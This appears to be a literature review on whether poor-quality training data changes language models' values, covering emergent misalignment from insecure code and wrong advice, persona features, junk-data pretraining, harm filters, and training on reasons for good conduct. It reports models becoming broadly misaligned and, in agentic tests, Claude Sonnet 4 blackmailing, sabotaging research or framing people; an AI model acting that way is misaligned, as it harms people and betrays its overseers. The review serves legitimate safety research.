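Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training a reward model to prefer truth also gives it a political preference. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and four sets of statements: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by other language models.

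Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair to address the same topic from the left and from the right, in a similar style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was usually larger in larger models. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

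Political content in the training facts doesn't seem to explain the result. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of the misconceptions and less than 1% of the other sets, and removed it before training. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning statements share some feature of wording, such as more frequent use of "not", by training a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. This model showed the same political lean on the facts that language models had written, but its results had no clear relationship to the original results on the other three sets.

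One reading is that the reward models did learn something about truth, and that truthfulness and left-leaning positions go together in the base models' training text. Ceron and colleagues observed that left-leaning documents on climate tend to appeal to scientific authority, and right-leaning ones to economic stability and sovereignty. Training on science questions could strengthen whatever the model associates with scientific writing, including its politics. This would be the coupling in learning that the linked view describes. It also fits the stronger left lean in larger models, which may have learned such associations better.

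The reward models may instead have learned accidental features of the datasets. Fulay and colleagues accept that this is possible, and the check on short runs of words would miss subtler features. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for the left than for the right.

The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, but they favoured the right on the death penalty and taxation. These results suggest that "truth leans left" and "the models lean left on everything" are both inadequate summaries. Many of the statements are also about what governments should do. Facts alone can't make such statements true or false, so a higher score for one of them is a preference, whatever the training data was meant to teach.

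If a developer used one of these reward models as an accuracy filter, it would score political statements differently even when neither had been shown to be false, so it would not be a neutral rule with unequal effects. A developer could test a quality filter for the same fault by scoring both statements in each pair and checking whether one side consistently scores higher. Because the paired statements match in topic and roughly in style, this test would come closer to isolating viewpoint than comparisons of whole datasets or county votes can.

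## Whether poor-quality data changes a model's values

Most tests of whether poorer data changes a model's values use fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. In these experiments, a few thousand bad answers on one subject can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, so quality and values are not fully separate. But some equally flawed answers do almost no harm. The effect depends heavily on what the user asked for, how the text is laid out and which model is trained on it.

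### Insecure code, and the same code for teaching

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the holes. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. On the eight main questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

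Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it still wrote insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

The teaching control matters because it separates the quality of an answer from the intention behind it. The code is equally flawed in both datasets, but only the dataset in which the assistant inserts security holes into an unsuspecting user's program changed the model's values. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to change them. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version is harmless because a well-meaning assistant could have written it, which fits the author-inference account. A quality classifier that scored only the code would give both datasets the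 same score.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that all four model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and two versions of Qwen, had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code.

Stating a good purpose for insecure code prevents most of the harm from training on it, but in some models part of the harm remains and appears only when a question resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and found almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they added a line about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same line, so the insecure code had some effect. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.

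### Lost safety training as an alternative explanation

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment training rather than giving the model a new character. He compared three versions of a Qwen model: the base model, the assistant made from it, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer about killing people, while the ordinary assistant gave it a much lower one. If Giordani is right, bad data damages values much as it might damage any other result of post-training.

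Erosion alone doesn't explain why the teaching dataset does so much less damage. Giordani therefore compared the changes that individual examples from the two datasets would make to the assistant's weights. These changes were often similar in direction for examples from the same dataset, but often unrelated or opposite for examples from different datasets. However, he first subtracted an average from the measurements, which can remove whatever the examples have in common. Nadaf kept the common part and found that the two datasets pushed a model towards harmful answers almost equally at the first training step.

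Two other results count against simple erosion. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared seven misaligned models with the pretrained model on 320 questions about harm. All seven had average scores that differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The correlation between their scores and the pretrained model's across questions averaged only 0.30, so the misaligned models had not simply gone back to their earlier behaviour.

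### Wrong advice in eight fields

Insecure code is an unusual kind of bad text, because a security hole can look like sabotage. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary wrong answers in health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

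Training on each set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank. Wrong mathematics had a similar effect, even though mistakes in algebra seldom hurt anyone. This is good evidence that training on poor-quality data changes a model's values, at least when the data consists of confident answers that an assistant gives to a user who trusts it.

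Training on subtly wrong answers misaligned models slightly more than training on obviously wrong ones. If a model's values simply declined with the quality of its data, the obvious errors should have had the larger effect. But part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

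Subtly wrong advice can be fluent, detailed and well organised, so a quality filter that selects for those features would tend to keep it. Even if the true gap is zero, removing crude nonsense would leave behind text that can do at least as much harm.

### Persona features inside the model

Wang and colleagues searched for characters inside GPT-4o, starting with 2.1 million internal features. They took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

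They named the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In their main set of models, the rise in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers on the main test.

The signs of such characters were more direct in models trained by reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, its written reasoning sometimes began to mention other identities, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". The reward was only a number, so the model had not copied these characters from example answers.

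Different features can produce different kinds of misconduct. Turning up the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm could produce factual errors. The mix of misconduct also varied with the training data. Models trained on code more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. So even if poor data worsens a model's values, it can do so in several ways, and one can occur without the others.

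### How much wrong data it takes

Real datasets contain both good and bad examples. Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, did the same for code, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 35 mixtures, three times each. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations rather than with secure code.

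| Wrong examples, and who tested them | When GPT-4o became misaligned |
|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Mildly at 25% wrong |
| Insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | Mildly at 75% wrong |
| Finance, health and law (Ouyang and colleagues) | Noticeably above 75% wrong |
| Code (Ouyang and colleagues) | Not at any mixture, up to 90% wrong |
| Insecure code among conversations (Dubiński and colleagues) | Below 0.4% of answers, up to 90% insecure |

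Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half the data must be correct before a model reliably recovers both its skill in the field and good conduct. They contradict themselves about smaller amounts of error. In the abstract, they write that 10% to 25% wrong data badly harms performance but not moral alignment. In the results, they call both effects insignificant, and in the discussion, they report ten times as many dangerous and misaligned answers. The table uses the description accompanying their graphs, in which conduct recovers with less correct data than performance does. If that description is right, some mixtures make a model worse at its job without noticeably changing its values, which is hard to reconcile with data quality and data values being a single axis.

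The result in the last row of the table depends on how the researchers asked the questions. When Dubiński and colleagues told the model to format its answer as Python code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

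Any single threshold for how much bad data changes a model's behaviour depends partly on the test used. Good data can confine the bad behaviour to situations that resemble the bad data, and a test that doesn't include those situations will miss it. This matters for web text because low-quality pages often have distinctive subjects and layouts.

### Junk posts and down-voted answers

These experiments used deliberately wrong answers, whereas much low-quality web text is merely trivial. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested such text by continuing the pretraining of four finished models on Twitter posts. They defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini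 separated junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, from thoughtful or informative posts. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, and every model was then trained on the same 5,000 instruction-following examples.

Reasoning got worse under both definitions of junk. Llama 3 8B started at 77.2% on a set of hard school science questions. Under the engagement definition, it scored 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. Under the quality definition, the scores were 76.6% and 67.7%. The model often skipped intermediate reasoning steps.

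Xing and colleagues measured personality with multiple-choice questions about what the model would do in given situations. The most striking result was a jump in Llama's psychopathy score. The table gives the psychopathy scores of all four models, out of 100, under the engagement definition.

| Model | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
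| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The junk scores are higher than the control scores in every row, but only Llama's score rose by a large amount, and about half of that rise also occurred with the control posts. In Qwen 3, training on junk lowered the score. Results were less consistent under the quality definition, which is closer to what web filters measure. Llama's psychopathy score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with junk alone. Its narcissism score was lower and its agreeableness score higher after junk than after the control posts.

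The control posts matched the engagement junk in amount of text, but the junk was angrier and about three times as negative in tone, so the two sets differed in attitude as well as quality. Junk raised a score for complying with harmful requests by 28.6 points when Xing and colleagues separated posts by length alone, and by 6.4 points when they separated them by popularity alone. Much of the apparent loss of ethics may therefore come from training on very short texts. The study is good evidence that junk harms reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it harms character.

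Zhang and colleagues used a comparison that isolates quality better. They trained models on either the top-voted or the most down-voted answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. People wrote both sets of answers, and the questions were the same. The down-voted answers caused more misalignment, as the training claim predicts. But the top-voted answers also caused broad misalignment, so low quality can't be the whole cause. Fine-tuning on human writing may disturb an assistant's behavior regardless of the writing's quality. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training GPT-4o on harmless human text made it slightly incoherent and misaligned within ten training steps.

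### The same content in another format

If quality and values lay on one axis, bad datasets should all push a model in roughly the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

The researchers first changed the format of the training examples while keeping the content. They turned bad medical advice into small computer programs that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to someone seeking help. They also used examples of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Earlier work had found that these cause misalignment, even though a taste is neither false nor dangerous. The advice format caused more misalignment than the code format, with an average difference of 52.5%. A measure of how wrong or harmful the content is could not predict this difference, because the content was the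 same in both formats.

For each trained model, Li and colleagues then computed a direction, a list of numbers that describes how the model's internal activity differs between misaligned and aligned answers. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average similarity |
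|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Datasets in similar formats gave similar directions, even when one contained dangerous advice and the other only odd tastes, while datasets in different formats gave directions that were weakly related or unrelated. A version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction from its internal activity cut this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

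Li and colleagues also found that a trained model misbehaved most on questions whose internal representation was close to that of the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73. Models that the researchers had only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

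Their results are strong evidence against a single internal scale from good to bad, but weaker evidence against personas in general. A model could learn that the assistant is malicious in certain kinds of conversation, which would produce the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues describe their findings as personas that depend on context. The results also don't necessarily contradict the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Two directions can share one component and still be dissimilar overall, and the two groups studied different models with different tools.

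### Why some bad examples matter more than others

A quality score treats a document's badness as a property of the document. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked how much each bad example contributes to misalignment, using Wang and colleagues' wrong advice on careers, education and cars. They estimated the influence of example m as

influence(m) = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓₘ

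Here φ measures how misaligned the model's answers are, and ∇φ is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises φ fastest. The model's error on example m is ℓₘ, and H describes how the total error curves around the current weights. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ approximates how the weights would move if example m counted slightly more in training. If that movement agrees in direction with ∇φ, the example makes the model more misaligned.

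Paulo and colleagues checked these estimates by retraining. A version of Olmo 3 trained on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth reduced it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth, about 1,200 examples, raised it to almost 55%. Training on the low-influence examples alone still misaligns a model, but in the full dataset they seem to dilute the more damaging ones.

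Wrongness explained only part of the difference. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and user vulnerability. Overconfident and clearly wrong answers tended to have more influence, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence, and removing the examples that a safety classifier judged most harmful hardly changed the misalignment rate.

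Which examples mattered also varied by model. For car advice, the rank correlation between different models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Repeated runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance doesn't explain the differences. Because a page's effect varies with the model, a fixed score for each page can't fully capture it.

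Part of the variation may arise because models learn less of everything from the least influential examples. Models trained only on the least influential fifth also gave less bad career advice. Influence scores may therefore measure how much a model learns from an example as well as what it learns.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for predicting misalignment from a dataset before anyone trains on it. Removing suspect examples from real post-training data usually improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about alignment, but it was unclear whether this also helped in open conversation.

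### What is known about pretraining

Web filters act on pretraining data, but nearly all the evidence above comes from further training of finished models. The effect is probably weaker in pretraining, where bad pages are scattered among billions of others by many authors. Fine-tuning on 6,000 wrong answers, by contrast, concentrates one message in a short burst, all in the assistant's own voice. Vetter and colleagues' finding that villainous web pages did not reliably make models harmful also suggests a weaker effect in pretraining.

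Pretraining text can affect a model's values. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the text said about AI. They then gave each model a choice between a well-behaved action and a tempting but harmful one. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced harmful choices from 45% to 31%, and adding invented documents about badly behaved AI raised them from 45% to 51%. The rise occurred only on the questions the added documents were based on.

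Some of the pretraining data's influence survived post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model that had been pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model pretrained with extra stories about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one pretrained on ordinary web text, so the values a model shows after pretraining don't reliably predict those it shows after post-training.

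These experiments varied the subject and message of the text, not its quality. All the models learned mainly from the same filtered web corpus, and software wrote both the positive and the negative stories about AI. The experiments show that developers can change a model's values through pretraining without changing how well the text is written. They did not test whether badly written or inaccurate pages change values by themselves.

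*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a test of how pretraining affects later emergent misalignment, using small artificial tasks instead of natural language. Changing the mixture of pretraining data had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task, but for a hard task, the ratio of the spread to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Repeating the test in natural language would mean training many large models from scratch, which the paper calls computationally prohibitive. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor.

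Researchers could run a smaller test by giving the same post-training to the two models that Penedo and colleagues trained with and without the educational filter, then comparing how they behave. To separate the effect of quality from that of subject matter, they would also need a third model, trained on random pages with the same mix of subjects as the filtered set, as in Wettig and colleagues' comparison.

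## Whether values can be changed without losing capability

The claim that values and capability are inseparable fails if anyone can change a model's values without changing its capability. Bhatia and colleagues' post-training experiments came close to showing this, but such findings depend on what was tested. A model can keep its average score while losing a skill that nobody measured, and it can behave better on one test of conduct without behaving better elsewhere. Developers can also change a model's values by adding or removing training text.

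### Quality filters and toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), changing one thing about the training text at a time. The models are old and small, but the study is still useful because it applied a quality filter and a harm filter to the same corpus. The quality filter was the classifier from Google's PaLM. The harm filter was Perspective API, which scores text for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups.

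The researchers applied each filter to C4 at several levels of strictness and trained a model on each filtered version. They then trained each model further on question answering and compared it with a model trained on all of C4. The table gives the average change over several kinds of question.

| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2% |
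| Quality | 46% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity | 61% | −2.7% |

The difference isn't due to the amount of text removed. When each filter left about three quarters of C4, the quality filter improved the answers and the toxicity filter made them worse. Removing the 8% of C4 that Perspective rated *least* toxic raised the average by 1.7%.

The quality filter also made models more likely to write toxic text, and books seem to be part of the reason. Books score well for quality, but the ones in The Pile contain more profanity and sexual content than its other sources. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of The Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. The toxicity filter made models less likely to write toxic text, but worse at recognising it.

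The quality filter increased toxic output, which is strong evidence against a single axis, since the filter should have reduced it if better text simply produced better values. But neither filter changed conduct without also changing capability, so the results don't clearly support two axes either. The drop in toxic output from the toxicity filter is also partly built into the design, because the study used Perspective both to select the text to remove and to score the models' output.

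These capability tests covered many subjects but only one skill, answering questions after extra training. A drop in scores is enough to show that a filter reduced capability, but steady scores would not have ruled out losses in other skills.

### What harm filters remove and quality filters keep

Quality filters may raise toxic output because they keep toxic text more often than other text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 100,000 documents. They looked at passages that mention a person listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. A quality classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that at least one harm filter had flagged. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged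 sentences were therefore about 1.26 times as common after the second filter as before it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted whose names the filters removed. They sorted people by gender and by origin. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
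|---|---|---|---|---|
| The banned words used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The harm filters removed women more often than men, and the quality classifiers removed men more often than women. The harm filters' purpose explains part of their gap. Among Western women, the occupation they removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the most common occupations of those in the samples. For Perspective, the gap is too small to matter much.

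The figures cover people mentioned in the text, not its authors, and only those well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no language models, so the figures concern only the selection of text. They do show that "removing harmful text" means different things with different filters. The classifier used for The Pile flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A loss of capability that researchers find with one harm filter may not occur with another.

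### Removing dangerous biology

A harm filter can target a subject instead of a tone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 relevant papers. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent such documents to a classifier, which could keep them in the training data.

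The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They measured weapons-related knowledge with harmless questions on neighbouring topics, where guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word).

| Filter | Weapons-related biology | Average of four general tests |
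|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict at first, gentler in the last stage | 30.4% | 57.9% |

The filtered models lost most of the biology knowledge that the filtering targeted, but their general average barely fell. They also relearned that biology more slowly than models that had only received safety training after pretraining, and the difference remained after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 300 million tokens of it.

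The general scores don't rule out a small loss of capability. The model in the last row averaged 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that difference comes from LAMBADA, where it scored 7 points higher. Removing virology text is unlikely to make a model better at finishing stories, so the gain is probably chance variation between training runs. If chance can move the average by nearly two points, a real loss of one point would be hard to detect.

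If the filter reduced any ability, it most likely did so in ordinary biology and medicine, which make up a small part of the four tests. Its list of terms includes "memory B cells" and "in situ hybridisation", which are common in harmless research. Only 44% of the documents it flagged in a varied test set were of the kind the researchers wanted to remove. The experiment is good evidence that the filter left general ability roughly intact, but it does not rule out some loss.

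Filtering also changed the models' capability and not their values. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it and answered well, so they were willing to answer but had lacked the knowledge. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, and fails for tendencies such as rudeness or readiness to help with a crime, which need no special knowledge. In support, they tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness. Those models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones.

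### Toxic text that made correction easier

For tendencies, removing the bad text may even be counterproductive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on C4 plus posts from the message board 4chan, with the share of 4chan posts ranging from 0 to 25%. They used the same amount of clean C4 text in every version and trained each version twice.

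As expected, the models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. But they were also better at distinguishing toxic text from harmless text, and they were easier to correct. The researchers mainly used activation steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activity away from toxicity while the model writes. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training text was 10% 4chan. It shows toxicity on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text.

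| Training text and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| With 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The fairest comparison is between models with a similar loss, such as those in the last two rows (2.88 and 2.85). Of these two, the model trained with toxic text from 4chan is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

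Steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting text. Weak steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 2.65, increasing its perplexity by about 3%. Strong steering cut its ToxiGen score to 2.6 but badly damaged the model, raising its loss to 3.23 and its perplexity by more than 80%.

Other correction methods gave mixed results. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and the clean model 38.9, with almost the same loss. After training on example answers alone, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3. Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of the prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance.

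The researchers tested the models on MMLU before correction and found that a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved scores. After correction, they measured general ability only by loss. Loss is a weak substitute for tests of skill, because a model can predict most words almost as well as before and still make more mistakes in a long calculation. The weak-steering result therefore supports only the claim that weak steering did little damage to text prediction.

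Even so, the experiment complicates the division of labour that the two-axis view recommends. Removing toxic text in pretraining may make it harder for a developer to set values later. The extra stories about badly behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added had a similar effect after post-training.

### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9% by adding documents about well-behaved AI, but only to 31% by filtering out discussion of AI.

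The researchers based the documents on 2,671 of their test questions, which they had drawn from articles about AI safety. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction stories in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

With so many documents per question, a model could have learned the answers instead of a general tendency. The researchers therefore held back another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, and produced no documents for them. Harmful choices on these fell from 40% to 6%, so the effect was not just memorisation. The held-back questions still closely resembled the others, though, because the same language model wrote both sets in the same two-option format and about the same worries. A model's choice between two options is also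 weaker evidence about its values than its behaviour over a long task.

The researchers tested capability on seven benchmarks after post-training. This table gives the scores for five of them and the average of all seven. The model in the last column was trained on the good examples only in an extra stage at the end, which made up about 1% of the base model's training.

| Test | Ordinary text | AI discussion filtered out | Good examples throughout | Good examples at the end |
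|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 85% | 83% | 74% | 83% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| Physical reasoning (PIQA) | 66% | 65% | 55% | 63% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| Average of all seven | 49% | 48% | 45% | 47% |

Average scores fell by only two to four points, so Tice and colleagues call the loss of capability minimal, but losses on some tests were larger. The model given good examples throughout training lost 11 points on both school science and physical reasoning. Guessing earns 50% on PIQA, the physical reasoning test, because each question has two options. If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the model fell from 0.32 to 0.10, losing most of its measured ability above chance.

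It is hard to say how much of this the added documents caused. The researchers trained each model only once because of the expense, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance. The losses also appeared on different tests in different runs. Adding the documents late lowered MMLU by six points but did not lower school science scores. A consistent harm to reasoning would probably have appeared on the same tests each time. The web corpus was tuned to do well on several of these benchmarks, and the researchers suggest that any text a developer adds will dilute it.

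This is the broadest set of capability tests among the experiments that changed a model's conduct through pretraining text. Conduct changed greatly on one kind of question, with a small or moderate loss elsewhere, some of which may be noise. Adding good examples only at the end of pretraining looks like the better tradeoff, since it took about a tenth as many added tokens or fewer. After post-training, and without any special instructions, the model trained this way made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw good examples throughout.

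### Why adding did more than filtering

Tice and colleagues attribute the advantage of adding documents over filtering to what the added documents contain. In many of them, an AI considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so a model trained on them has examples of how such a choice should end. The filtered model has little to guide it in a serious dilemma because its training data contains almost no examples of an AI facing one.

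Adding good documents can also change the balance of a corpus more than filtering does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a corpus contains 60 documents about AI behaving badly and 40 about AI behaving well. The real filter was a list of terms that removed most discussion of AI, good and bad, along with stories about hostile machines. If it catches 90% of both kinds, it leaves six bad documents and four good ones, so the good share stays at 40%, whereas a perfect filter would raise it to 100%. Adding 900 good documents to the original 100 raises the good share to 94%.

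On this account, filtering did worse partly because the filter was crude. A filter that could tell good conduct from bad might do better, but it would still leave the model with few good examples. A model with both filtering and good examples did about as well as one with good examples alone. This makes adding examples attractive to developers, who can do it without removing the 9.3% of pretraining documents that the filter flagged.

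Adding text does not work for every purpose. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their biology filter by adding documents full of false biology, but these often made the filtered models score higher on weapons-related questions, perhaps because the models became familiar with the vocabulary and guessed better. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples changed a model's default behavior but did not protect it from emergent misalignment when it later received bad training.

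### Training on reasons for good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which training examples improve the conduct of an existing assistant. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it worked on its own and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. They then trained it on several sets of examples and repeated the tests.

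| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant does nothing wrong | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

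The assistant acts equally well in the first two rows, and only the explanations differ. Training on good actions alone removed about a third of the misconduct, while training on actions with reasons removed most of it. More surprisingly, the advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though in the advice examples the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

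The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should act and why. Without this final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues describe this as a lesson about data quality. Here a "better" answer is one that agrees more closely with the constitution, so quality already includes values. This limits how much the result supports the one-axis view, even though better examples gave the model better values. The result doesn't show whether a clearer style or fewer factual errors would have had the same effect, and a web filter scores something quite different from agreement with the constitution.

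Training on documents helped too. The researchers trained a base model on texts about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AI, then trained it on general conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. This agrees with Tice and colleagues' results, which came from much less capable models.

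### How far the improvement carries over

A model that improves on one test has not necessarily changed its values. Kutasov and colleagues checked this with automated audits, in which another model tests for many kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the original test nearly eliminated misconduct on that test but did little to improve the audit results. Training on advice produced the best overall audit score for misaligned behaviour, although it used the least text.

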